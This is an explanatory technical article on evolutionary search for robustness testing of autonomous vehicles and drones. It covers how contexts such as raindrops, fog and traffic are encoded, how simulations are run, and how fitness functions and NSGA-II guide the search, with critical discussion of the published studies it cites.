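# Evolutionary search for robustness testing of autonomous systems across large spaces of operating contexts

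## Operating contexts, simulation and evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary search for robustness testing is a method for finding conditions under which an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a mobile robot, behaves badly. The tester specifies which operating conditions can vary, such as fog density or sensor noise, and by how much. A program then simulates the system under a few of the possible settings, keeps the most informative ones, recombines and alters them to make new ones, and repeats. Software engineers have long used similar searches to find inputs that expose faults in programs. Autonomous systems make the search harder because weather, light, traffic and sensor faults combine in far more ways than anyone can try.

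### A raindrop on the lens

An object detector in a self-driving car draws labelled boxes around the cars and people in a camera image. If it was trained on pictures from clear days, rain can cause it to miss a car, because a drop on the camera acts as an extra lens and blurs part of the image. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) describes this optical effect for droplets on a windshield. Only some drops will make the detector miss a car, and its developers do not know in advance which ones. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives a small example using an image classifier that labels 91% of its test pictures correctly. Adding one synthetic drop to a photograph of a car leaves the label correct, but adding a different drop to the same photograph changes it.

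Real rain can severely degrade pedestrian detection. For *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) filmed a pedestrian from a research vehicle. Their detector found the pedestrian in every frame in dry weather with a clean lens, but in only 8.3% of frames in the rain. The test used one small detector, one camera and 100 seconds per condition, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

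In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures and tested them on pictures taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there. Relative to clear weather, it fell by 19 to 35% in rain and by 50 to 63% at night, but by at most 3% in fog. The clear and bad-weather pictures come from different datasets, so differences in streets and cameras may account for part of each drop. A 24% drop in rain is also an average over 1,661 photographs, so a developer can't tell from it which rain conditions lower the score.

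Waiting for failures on the road is dangerous, and it is also a poor way to find them. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a detector can find fewer of the real objects in bad weather while its confidence scores stay the same, and nothing in the car's own records marks the objects it missed. Measurements by Mahin and colleagues fit this. At night, the detection score of YOLOv8n, the lightest of their five detectors, fell by 57.5%, yet the average gap between its confidence and its actual correctness was 0.014, slightly smaller than the 0.016 in clear daylight. That average covers only the boxes the detector draws, so it excludes any car the detector misses.

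### Contexts, phenomena and robustness

An *operating context* is one specific setting of the environment in which the system runs, such as a raindrop of a given size at a given place on the lens. Rain on the lens is an *environmental phenomenon*, a kind of condition that one or more parameters describe. The tester chooses the parameters and a range for each, and the *context space* is the set of all contexts that those ranges allow. This space grows quickly, because if each drop has four parameters with ten values each, one drop has 10,000 contexts and two drops at once have 100 million.

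A *source of uncertainty* is any factor that may change the system's behaviour but whose value in operation is unknown at design time. Examples include weather, brake wear, sensor noise and the behaviour of nearby drivers.

*Robustness* is the degree to which behaviour stays acceptable when conditions vary. Mahin and colleagues measure it by dividing each detector's average score in bad weather by its score in clear weather. Faster R-CNN has the highest ratio, 0.80, compared with 0.75 for YOLO11m. However, YOLO11m performs better in bad weather, with an average score of 0.51 against 0.45. Its ratio is lower because its lead over Faster R-CNN is even larger in clear weather. "More robust" can therefore mean "loses a smaller share" or "still works better", and the two meanings can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

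### Known unknowns, and conditions nobody thought of

Langford calls the raindrop a "known unknown" for a detector trained only on clear images. Its developers can describe what a drop looks like but cannot predict how it will affect the detector. Evolutionary search suits this situation because developers can generate contexts from the description and use the search to look for the effects.

The search can only combine conditions that the tester has listed. If the list includes rain and fog, the search may find a surprising combination of the two, but it will never produce a plastic bag stuck to the lens. Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng (2012), in *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, consider it often infeasible to anticipate every condition that an adaptive system will encounter. Such a system monitors itself and its surroundings and reconfigures itself when they change.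 Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) surveyed 51 researchers in that field for *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, and over 70% believed that engineers can build these systems to cope with unanticipated change. But the survey records specialists' opinions about their own subject and concerns systems that adjust in operation, so it is no reason to think that a test before release can cover what its designers left out.

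Engineers also divide uncertainty by its nature. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is real variability in the world, such as where a drop lands. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not having checked what a drop in that place does. Testing reduces only epistemic uncertainty, because it can show which drops are harmful but not which one will fall next.

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveys 186 papers published since 2015 on systems in which software senses and controls physical processes, such as cars, drones, factories and power grids. It sorts the uncertainties in these papers into 16 categories, and a paper can count in more than one. Environmental uncertainty, meaning conditions around the system that it does not control, appears in 53 papers (28.5%), while uncertainty about safety, specifications and testing appears in 89. Of the 53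 environmental papers, 28 are also in the safety group, which suggests that researchers study the environment mostly because it threatens a safety claim.

The 28.5% share describes one research community and is probably a poor guide to others. Khan and colleagues say that their survey is not strictly systematic. They searched mainly in a fixed list of software and systems venues, and 72 of the 186 papers came from a single journal on industrial informatics. The list leaves out the main robotics and computer-vision conferences, where much of the work on cameras in bad weather appears.

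### Why the tests run in simulation or on altered recordings

A tester who wants to compare the effects of two raindrops needs the same street, traffic and light both times, but can't control these conditions, or the raindrops themselves, in the real world. Physical trials are also slow, and the ones of most interest end in a crash. Langford likewise notes that simulation saves time and avoids damage to hardware in evolutionary robotics, where researchers evolve the controllers or bodies of robots.

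The cheaper of the two options is to alter recordings. The tester takes a real camera image and adds the condition to it by computer. Langford writes this as

x′ = T(g, x)

where x is the original sensor data, g is the list of parameter values that defines the context, T is the procedure that adds the condition, and x′ is the result. For a raindrop, g holds such things as position and size. The formula also makes the idea of a known unknown exact: the tester has T and can choose any g, but has to run the detector on x′ to learn what happens. Altered recordings come with a practical bonus. People have already marked where the cars are in x, and a drop on the lens does not move them, so a program can check the detector's answers without new labelling.

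A recording, however, does not change in response to the vehicle's actions. If the detector misses a car and the vehicle fails to brake, the next recorded frame is the same as if it had braked. To see the consequences, the tester needs a *closed-loop* simulation, in which each action of the vehicle changes what its sensors receive next. Some recent work combines recordings with closed-loop simulation. *GSRAIN* (2026) describes a method that adds physically calibrated rain to three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded driving scenes. As the rain grew heavier, one detector's confidence that a truck was a truck fell from 0.63 to 0.41, and at 8.5 millimetres of rain per hour it labelled the truck a car. In closed-loop runs where another vehicle cut in ahead, collisions occurred at 8.5 and 12.0 millimetres per hour. Because the scene stays fixed and only the rain changes, the errors can be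 attributed to rain much more confidently than when the clear and wet pictures come from different datasets.

The drawback of simulation is the *reality gap*, the difference between behaviour in simulation and behaviour in the world. Langford's synthetic drops are stationary hemispheres. Real drops also run and streak, and they bend light into the camera from outside its view. Langford assumes the gap is small enough to ignore. That is reasonable for a study of the search method, but somebody deciding whether a car is safe would have to check the assumption.

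### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An *evolutionary algorithm* uses simple arithmetic to repeatedly select, recombine and randomly alter a population of candidates. For example, a tester who wants to know when an automated car brakes too late might vary the fog density, the height of the sun and the distance to the car in front.

1. The tester encodes each context as a *genome*, a list of numbers. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1, then (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) means thick fog, a low sun and a medium distance.
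2. The program draws a first *population* of genomes at random, perhaps 20 of them.
3. It carries out an *evaluation* of each one: it runs the car once in simulation under that context and measures what happens. The measurements form a *behaviour vector*, which some papers call a phenome. It might hold the braking delay and the smallest gap to the car ahead.
4. It computes a *fitness* for each context, the score by which the search prefers one candidate to another. Here a smaller gap could earn a higher score.
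5. *Selection* picks the parents. A common way is to draw a few genomes at random and take the fittest of them, so that good contexts usually win but weaker ones sometimes get through.
6. *Crossover* combines two parents. Cut (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.3) after the first number, join the start of one to the end of the other, and the child is (0.9, 0.7, 0.3), which has the fog of the first parent with the sun and the distance of the second.
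7. *Mutation* shifts some of the numbers slightly at random, for instance the 0.3 to 0.26.
8. The children form the next *generation*, and the program returns to step 3. It stops when the *budget* runs out, that is, the number of evaluations or the computing time that the tester has allowed, or when the results no longer improve.

Twenty contexts per generation over 50 generations require 1,000 evaluations. If each takes a minute and they run one after another, the search takes about 17 hours. Nearly all of that time is spent in step 3 and almost none on the genetic operations, so testers count evaluations when they compare methods. Many versions of the algorithm also keep an *archive*, a separate collection of the best contexts from all generations, so that these are kept even if they drop out of the population.

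The loop saves effort only when the score of one context helps predict the scores of others. If the car barely stops in thick fog with a short gap, a context with slightly thicker fog is more likely to expose a failure than a randomly chosen one. If failures are scattered randomly through the context space, the children of good parents do no better than random contexts. Nearly every step also involves chance, so two runs with the same settings can end with different contexts, and a single run is weak evidence about the method.

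### Where the idea came from

Search-based software testing is the oldest part of this work. A program has too many possible sets of inputs to test them all, so engineers had computers search for the test cases that did best on some measure, such as how much of the code they executed or how many faults they exposed. Langford names EvoSuite and Sapienz as tools that evolve tests in this way, and contrasts them with two simpler methods. Grid search tries every combination of values, which takes too much computing time when there are many parameters or each trial is long. Random search usually takes less, but its results vary a lot from run to run.

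A search that rewards progress towards a single goal may settle on the first decent answer and never leave it, so a tester who rewards near-collisions can end up with 20 versions of the same one. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves", because the steps that lead to a hard goal often do not look like progress towards it. Their alternative, novelty search, drops the goal and rewards a candidate for differing from those already found. This is useful to testers because they often cannot say beforehand what the worst failure will look like.

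In the same year, Ramirez, Jensen and colleagues brought novelty search to the testing of adaptive systems with Loki, a tool from Michigan State University. Loki, described in *Automatically Exploring How Uncertainty Impacts Behavior of Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, searches for combinations of environmental conditions that make a system violate its requirements. It also looks for "latent" behaviours, which violate no stated requirement but are unexpected and unwanted. They applied Loki to an autonomous vehicle system and reported several undesirable behaviours.

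Research then moved to learned components. An engineer can read the rules in conventional control software and guess where rain might make them fail. A deep neural network instead learns its behaviour from training examples, and a gap in those examples shows only when the network fails. Enki, the tool in Langford's dissertation, searches for such gaps by evolving contexts that make a network behave in as many different ways as possible. Betty Cheng, who supervised the dissertation, also helped develop Loki. The programme of SEAMS (2026), a symposium on adaptive and self-managing software, lists another tool from her group, EvoDriver, which uses novelty search to evolve test suites for autonomous vehicles. Three of the main tools in this line of research come from one laboratory, so agreement among their results counts for less than agreement between independent groups would.

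The field has grown large enough to need shared infrastructure. *Drivora* (2026) presents infrastructure for search-based testing that connects 12 driving systems through one interface and expresses existing test methods in a single scenario format. It leaves a broad comparison of those methods across different driving systems to future work.

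## Describing the contexts to be searched

Before an evolutionary search can start, the tester has to choose the parameters and their ranges, and supply a program that turns any genome into something the system can sense. Mistakes here are easy to miss because a search of a badly described space still runs and returns contexts.

### A raindrop as four numbers

In the formula x′ = T(g, x), the search varies only g, the list of parameter values. For a drop on the lens, Langford gives the example

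g = {x = 0.5, y = 0.5, radius = 0.1, blur = 0.02}

The first two numbers put the drop's centre in the middle of the image. (This x is a position, but the x in the formula is the whole image.) The radius is a tenth of the image's width, and the blur is slight. Images in KITTI, a public dataset of street photographs taken from a car, are about 1,242 pixels wide and 375 high, so the centre is about 621 pixels from the left and 187 from the top, and the radius is about 124 pixels. T traces rays of light through the drop to compute what the camera would record, and returns the altered image x′.

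Changing the first number to 0.9 moves the drop to the right-hand side, where it may cover a parked car instead of the road ahead. The tester applies each drop to many photographs and measures the detector's performance across all of them, so that the result depends more on the drop than on the scenery in any one picture.

Parameters come in different units, so the program rescales each one to run from 0 to 1:

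gene = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If the radius can range from 0 to 33% of the image width, a radius of 10% is scaled to 0.10 / 0.33, or about 0.30. Without this scaling, a mutation of 0.1 would be a large change to a radius but a negligible one to an angle in degrees.

### Seventeen parameters for the weather

Langford's dissertation contains a specification for four phenomena that a program can add to street photographs.

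| Phenomenon | Parameters | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2 | density and intensity, 0 to 100% |
| Lens flare | 7 | light source: horizontal position 0 to 100% of image width, vertical position 0 to 50% of image height, radius 0 to 10% of width; halo width and spacing of the "ghost" spots, 0 to 100% of image radius; colour distortion, 0 to 100%; blur radius, 3 to 20% of width |
| Raindrop on the lens | 4 | horizontal and vertical position, 0 to 100%; radius, 0 to 33% of width; blur, 3 to 6% of width |
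| Falling rain | 4 | angle, 45° to 135°; density and intensity, 0 to 100%; random seed, 0 to 100 |

The number of parameters depends on how a programmer draws the effect and has little to do with how dangerous the effect is. With ten values per parameter, fog has 100 contexts and lens flare has 10 million. All 17 parameters together would give 10¹⁷ contexts, but Langford searched the four phenomena separately, so none of those searches had more than seven parameters.

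Each range also reflects a judgement about which conditions the system may meet. The light source behind the flare stays within one half of the image height, presumably the upper half, where the sun is, which would leave out glare from headlights or a wet road. The blur of a raindrop starts at 3% of the image width, so a search with this specification cannot produce the example drop above, whose blur is 2%. A tester who sets a range too narrow gets no warning, because the results include only contexts within it.

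A percentage such as "60% rain intensity" also cannot be looked up in a weather record, so the tester cannot tell whether the top of the range is a shower or a cloudburst. Physical units help but are not enough. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which concerns artificial rain for testing the sensors of automated vehicles, argues that the artificial rain must match real rain in the sizes and speeds of its drops as well as in intensity, and that the sensors and their software must respond to it as they would to real rain.

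### Real numbers, categories and seeds

Langford's method accepts real numbers, integers and categories, and converts all of them to the range 0 to 1. The conversion suits real numbers best, since a small increase in the converted value for fog density makes the fog slightly thicker. For an integer such as the number of parked cars, from 0 to 4, each value occupies a fifth of the range, so many small mutations change nothing. Categories are more awkward because the conversion places them in the order the tester listed them. If asphalt, gravel and cobbles each occupy a third of the range, in that order, a small mutation can turn asphalt into gravel but never into cobbles.

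Compass directions also need careful encoding. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024) lists the direction of the sun, from 0° to 360°, among the weather settings of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The directions 359° and 1° are almost the same but lie at opposite ends of the scale. Encoding the angle as its sine and cosine removes this jump.

The rainfall specification includes a *random seed*, the number that starts a random-number generator and so determines the pattern of the streaks. Neighbouring seeds, such as 41 and 42, give unrelated patterns. The detector's score would probably follow a trend as rain intensity changes, but it would vary erratically from one seed to the next. The search therefore has no gradient across seeds, meaning no direction in which the score tends to rise, so trying the seed after a promising one is no better than drawing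 a new one at random.

Game designers faced this problem earlier, when they began to evolve levels and maps. In *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues (2011) recommend an encoding with high *locality*, in which a small change to the genome causes, on average, a small change in the result and its score. They give the example of a maze, for which a designer can store the content of every cell, a list of walls, a set of reusable wall patterns, a list of desired properties such as the number of rooms, or only a random seed. Storing every cell lets the search reach any maze but requires a long genome. More indirect encodings are shorter, but some mazes may correspond to no genome, and the designer has no simple way to find out which.

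The evidence on seeds is more mixed than the argument suggests. *Adapting Procedural Content Generation to Player Personas Through Evolution* (2021) describes a game in which evolving only the seed worked about as well as evolving all the parameters. However, the other parameters had random values in the first population, so selection could still favour good values. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026), which evolves flood defences for cities, describes the role of locality as unresolved. It finds high-locality encodings more reliable on average, and reports that when locality is low, it is hard to predict whether evolution will beat random search.

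A tester can hold the random seed fixed so that differences between contexts come from the rain's angle, density and intensity, but the findings may then apply only to one pattern of streaks. Running each context with several seeds and averaging the results avoids this problem but multiplies the number of runs. Either way, the tester has to record the seed, because nobody can reproduce a failure without it.

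### Altered recordings and closed-loop simulators

When the tester alters a recording, g describes only what T adds, because the street, the traffic and the light come with x. A closed-loop simulator has no fixed x to alter. It computes each new state of the world from the context, the current state and the vehicle's latest action:

s(t+1) = F(g, s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state at time t, a(t) is what the vehicle does, and F stands for the simulator.

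According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), tests on recordings do not measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery from a mistake. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such tests also place the system only in situations that the recorded driver got into. If that driver kept to the lane, the system never has to steer back from the lane's edge.

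Several researchers have measured how well a model's scores on recorded data predict its driving. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) ran 82 variants of one driving model on simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They compared each variant's errors on recorded data with its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Two established error measures reached correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their own measure, which gives more weight to moments when the model is uncertain, reached 0.69.

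*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for newer scores that check, among other things, whether a planned path would hit something or leave the road. These scores put driving methods in much the same order as closed-loop tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only eight methods had both kinds of result, and the figures came from published work rather than a controlled experiment. When Aich and colleagues tried a score of this kind in CARLA, it tracked driving performance less closely than their own measure. They suspect that its assumptions about how other road users react are too generous.

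Both studies tested driving models rather than detectors, and neither searched for bad weather, so their numbers do not carry over directly to raindrops on photographs. They still give a reason to choose the test method according to the claim being tested. A detector has a correct answer in every frame, so altering recordings is a sensible way to find conditions that confuse it, and it takes little computation. Finding out whether the car then crashes requires closed-loop simulation, where each evaluation takes more computation and chance events can make the same context end differently on a second run.

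### Encoding a whole driving scene

In a closed-loop simulator, the tester must specify the road, traffic and timing as well as the weather. Engineers describe such scenes at four levels, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces to the PEGASUS research project. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in on a wet motorway", and an abstract scenario puts that description into a formal language. A logical scenario defines a context space by giving each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value to give a single context.

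*Drivora* shows what a concrete scenario contains in practice. Its template, which runs in CARLA, has entries for:

- the vehicles under test, each with a start, a destination and a start time;
- other vehicles and pedestrians, each with a type, a path and a start time;
- fixed obstacles and their positions;
- the town and the part of its map where the scene takes place;
- cloud, rain, wind, fog and the position of the sun;
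- how long each traffic light stays green, yellow and red.

The template is called OpenScenario, although it is separate from OpenSCENARIO, the scenario language that RoadLogic uses.

Drivora represents every manoeuvre as *waypoints*, positions that a vehicle passes in order, so a lane change is a row of waypoints crossing from one lane to the next. This lets a single format serve many testing tools, but it makes genomes long. Three other cars with ten waypoints each, two coordinates per waypoint and one start time per car require 63 numbers. A random change to one waypoint can also put a kink in the path that no driver would follow. If the tester instead encodes a lane change by its starting point, duration and target lane, three numbers are enough and every mutation is still a lane change, but the encoding cannot represent a driver who abandons the change halfway. Learned encodings can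 also shorten the genome.

Timing parameters tend to suit evolutionary search. Delaying a car's cut-in by a tenth of a second usually changes the gap to that car only slightly, so a search can close in on the timing that makes the gap too small.

Roads are harder to vary. Drivora picks a stretch of road from CARLA's existing towns, so a search cannot produce a junction that none of those towns contains. Other tools generate the road itself, and *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a competition for tools that design difficult roads for lane-keeping systems.

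Contexts for drones need other entries. In *AutonomyLens* (2026), a drone scenario covers the terrain, the wind and the quality of satellite navigation, together with stressors such as gusts, or leaves that hide the person the drone is following. Some tests use a much smaller description. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) place two box-shaped obstacles near a drone's flight path and describe them with ten numbers: the width, height, rotation and two centre coordinates of each. They express the positions relative to the flight path, so the same ten numbers give the same layout on any route. They warn that the drone may still behave differently, because it may arrive at a different speed or heading. A context that leaves out such starting conditions is incomplete, and two evaluations of it can give different results because of conditions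 missing from its genome.

### Conditions that depend on each other

Crossover and mutation treat the numbers in a genome as independent, but weather variables depend on one another. CARLA has separate settings for cloud and precipitation, each from 0 to 100%, so a search can produce a downpour from a cloudless sky. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes such dependencies for self-driving trains. Heavy rain reduces visibility, snow falls mostly in winter, when the sun is lower, and fog is more likely in the morning and evening than at noon.

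Wiesbrock's remedy is to add season, time of day and temperature as common causes. The tester states how often each value occurs on its own and describes the links between parameters with simple functions. An algorithm then combines these into a Bayesian network, a model of which quantities depend on which and how strongly. The network is meant to produce test cases in realistic proportions, so that the tester can estimate how often a system fails. A search for failures does not need realistic proportions, so its genome could hold just the date, the hour and the rain intensity, and the program could calculate the height of the sun and a plausible visibility from them.

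However, realism constraints can exclude too much. Snow in a heatwave is impossible, but heavy rain under a low, bright sun is only uncommon, and it combines glare with a wet lens. A model limited to typical weather would omit the sort of context the tester is looking for. It is safer to exclude only impossible contexts from the search and assess afterwards how likely each result is.

### Invalid contexts

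Some genomes describe impossible scenes, such as two cars in the same place. In the drone tests of Shrinah and colleagues, the obstacles must not overlap and must lie inside a 70 by 40 metre area. A tester can deal with violations of such rules in several ways.

*Rejecting* is the simplest way to handle invalid genomes: the program checks each new genome and discards the invalid ones before the simulation starts. A geometric check takes far less time than a simulated flight, so rejecting adds little computing time unless valid genomes are very rare. *Repairing* changes the genome until it is valid, for instance by pushing two overlapping boxes apart. It discards no candidates, but many genomes may end up as the same repaired context, often one with the boxes just touching. *Penalising* keeps invalid genomes but lowers their score according to how badly they break the rules, so the search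 can cross an invalid region to reach a valid one beyond it. The penalty has to be large enough to offset the high scores that invalid contexts may get, for instance when a drone starts inside a wall and behaves very unusually.

The tester can also build the generator so that it produces only valid contexts. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) sets the ranges for an obstacle so that it stays inside the permitted area at any rotation. These ranges exclude some valid contexts. A box 10 metres square has a diagonal of about 14 metres, so its centre must stay about 7 metres from every edge, although 5 metres would be enough when its sides are parallel to the edges. To test closer to the boundary, a tester would have to check each rotation separately.

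Checks before the run do not catch every problem. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write variants of a known driving failure. Because the model may supply invalid coordinates or implausible positions, a program first checks each road user's position and whether the vehicle can complete its route. After the run, it marks unreliable executions as invalid instead of counting them as passes. The same rule matters in an evolutionary search. If the program counts a simulator crash as a safe drive, the search will steer away from that region. If it counts the crash as a driving failure, the population may fill with contexts that break only the simulator.

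### Contexts that no system could pass

A valid context can still be an unfair test. Langford's experiments varied image brightness and contrast from 0 to 1. At zero brightness the picture is black, and at zero contrast it is uniformly grey. Every detector fails on such pictures, so they can't be used to find gaps in a detector's training, but a search that rewards low accuracy will favour them.

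Raindrops cause the same problem less obviously. The largest drop in the weather specification has a radius of a third of the image width, about 410 pixels in a KITTI photograph that is only 375 pixels high. It only blurs what is behind it, so a detector may still find a nearby truck, but a distant pedestrian may vanish completely. Langford advises checking that a drop does not wholly obscure the object before using the picture for training. Testers need to make the same check for each image, since the same drop can cover the car in one photograph and miss it in the next. A program can use the existing labels to calculate how much of each object the drop leaves clear, and ignore objects whose clear portion is below some minimum.

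A fully blocked lens is an unfair test of the detector, but it is a fair closed-loop test of a complete vehicle, because a car should slow down or stop when its camera is blocked.

### What the description leaves out

The search misses phenomena that nobody modelled, as well as the unmodelled parts of phenomena that the tester did include. Langford's raindrop genome can encode only one stationary drop, so evolution cannot produce a streak or a second drop. Drivora gives each pedestrian a fixed path, so its template cannot represent someone who turns back on seeing the car until a tester adds an entry for such behaviour.

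To let the search combine fog with a raindrop, the tester applies one transformation to the result of the other:

x′ = T_drop(g_drop, T_fog(g_fog, x))

The program has to add the fog first and then blur the foggy scene, because the fog lies between the camera and the street while the drop sits on the lens. The search can then find that a light fog and a small drop, each harmless alone, together hide a cyclist. But it will find only the interactions that the transformations can produce. In real fog, the beams of oncoming headlights scatter into a bright haze. If the fog model only makes the picture paler and the flare model only adds spots and halos, no setting of their nine parameters will reproduce that haze.

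## Choosing what the search should reward

The description of the contexts limits which ones the program can try, and the fitness formula determines which of those it keeps and breeds from. The obvious formula, which gives a context 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't, is nearly useless at the start. If one context in a thousand causes a failure, a first population of 20 will almost always score 20 zeros, so selection can't favor any context over another. Testers therefore reward something that changes gradually, such as how close the car came to a crash. However, a context can then score well without being anywhere near a failure.

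### One measure of danger

A common choice is the smallest gap between the vehicle under test and any other road user during the run:

fitness(g) = −min over t of gap(t)

Because of the minus sign, a smaller gap gives a higher score. Three contexts with smallest gaps of 8, 3 and 0.5 metres score −8, −3 and −0.5. The third is therefore the most likely to be chosen as a parent, even though all three drives ended safely.

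*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar margin for a car that has to stay in its lane. The margin is the smallest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance from the lane's centre to the car's centre of mass. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays by at most 1.7 metres has a margin of 0.3 metres. The search looks for low margins, and a negative one means that the car's centre of mass has left the lane. About half the car is over the line by then, so a tester who counts one wheel over the line as a failure would also have to subtract half the car's width.

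A single measure works well when it shrinks steadily as the search nears a failure, as the gap between two cars usually does when one cuts in a little later each time. The same steadiness also leads the search to repeated failures, because small changes to a context that causes a collision usually cause the same collision. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023) warn in *BehAVExplor* that searching only for safety violations may return many redundant tests and failures, and somebody has to analyse each one.

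*Dynasto* (2026) describes a tool that trains an adversary vehicle and searches over the starting conditions of the scene. Even after the tool had removed duplicates, roughly 200 failures per driving system fell into only about 12 patterns. Genetic search over the starting conditions found slightly more patterns than random search, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a search that is good at finding failures may be no better than random search at finding different kinds of failure.

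### Several objectives at once

Often the tester wants two things that conflict. A black picture defeats every detector, so the interesting contexts are those that do a lot of damage while leaving the picture legible. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, turn this into two objectives. Damage is the model's score on clean inputs minus its score on altered ones, with negative values set to zero. Fidelity is how closely the altered inputs resemble the originals. They scale both to run from 0 to 1. Here are six invented contexts for a car's camera:

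| Context | Damage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| A: dense fog and a large drop | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: dense fog | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C: large drop | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D: small drop | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| E: glare | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| F: colour shift | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The simplest way to handle two objectives is to add them with weights. With a weight of 0.8 on damage and 0.2 on fidelity, A scores highest, at 0.74. With the weights reversed, D scores highest, at 0.76. The tester has to pick the weights before seeing any results. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) describes a tool that balances two such scores with a single weight. The weight made a difference in 34 of the 39 test problems. In those 34, the share of runs that exposed a failure was 2 to 62 percentage points higher with the best weight than with the worst, and 23.6 points higher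 on average.

*Pareto dominance* compares contexts without weighting the objectives. One context dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates E because it does more damage (0.7 against 0.5) and keeps more fidelity (0.5 against 0.4). Neither B nor C dominates the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of contexts that no other context dominates, which here are A, B, C and D.

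NSGA-II, the algorithm that Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, builds its selection on this idea. In each generation it works as follows:

1. It pools the parents and the children, so that a good parent never loses its place to a worse child.
2. It sorts the pool into fronts. The first front holds the contexts that nothing dominates. It sets these aside, finds the contexts that nothing in the remainder dominates, and continues until it has placed them all. In the example, the second front is E and the third is F.
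3. It fills the next generation from the first front, then the second, and so on.
4. When a front is too large for the remaining places, it keeps the contexts with the most empty space around them, which it measures by *crowding distance*.

Suppose there is room for only three of the six. The first front has four members, so the algorithm must drop one. It always keeps the two ends of a front, here A and D. For each of the others, it takes the difference between the two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the front's range on that objective, and adds up the results. B lies between A and C, so its total is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.7 + (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.05. C lies between B and D, so its total is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.7 + (0.9 − 0.5)/0.8 = 1.21. The algorithm drops B because its smaller total means it is in a more crowded position.

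The example also shows two weaknesses in the search. A survives every round because it sits at the end of the front, although its picture may be too degraded for any detector, so the tester still needs to set a minimum for fidelity. The search also drops E before any other context, because the others score better. If glare confuses the detector for reasons unrelated to fog or raindrops, the search has then lost a separate weakness in the detector. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) discuss this gap between good scores and good coverage in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* They argue that the failures a search finds should be spread over the whole failure region, the part of the context space in which the system fails.

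Arif and colleagues measured how much two objectives help, using an image classifier, a text model and a code-writing model rather than vehicles. They first tested all 1,296 combinations of four alterations at six levels each, which gave them the true Pareto front. They then scored each search by how early it found that front, on a scale where random search gets about 0.5. The two-objective search scored between 0.65 and 0.73. A search that rewarded only damage scored between 0.19 and 0.38, well below random search, presumably because it used its budget on ruined inputs.

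Arif and colleagues' other results are less favourable to the two-objective search. Rewarding only fidelity scored between 0.61 and 0.77. Since 0.77 is higher than any score of the full method, one objective was enough on at least one benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that both are necessary. They also tried two ordinary searches that rewarded the smaller of the two values. One or other of these beat NSGA-II in five of eight comparisons, even though the settings had been chosen to suit NSGA-II. NSGA-II won both comparisons on images, the case closest to a car's camera. They attribute its wins to broad fronts, which contain many different trade-offs.

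### Many interactions, few vehicles

Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, apply NSGA-II to traffic. Their tool, EVITA, puts several self-driving cars on the same road, all running the software under test, and varies their starting positions, speeds and destinations and the timing of the traffic lights. It counts an *interaction* whenever a car changes its planned path and a nearby vehicle, traffic light or sign probably explains the change. It sorts interactions into eight types by the direction in which the plan shifted, for instance "left" or "back and to the right". Each scenario s then gets three scores:

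- the number of interactions, added up over all cars and time steps, which the search maximises;
- diversity, min over i of ‖c(s) − c(sᵢ)‖, which it also maximises, where c(s) lists how many interactions of each type occurred and the sᵢ are the earlier scenarios;
- the number of cars, which it minimises, because a crash between two cars is easier to debug than one among eight.

The diversity formula rewards quantity as well as variety. For example, suppose there are two interaction types, left and right, and two earlier scenarios with counts of (4, 0) and (1, 1). A new scenario with (0, 5) is nearly the reverse of the first and scores 4.1. One with (9, 0) scores higher, at 5, although it only repeats the first scenario's interaction more often. Dividing each list of counts by its total before comparing them would remove this effect, and the first objective already rewards quantity.

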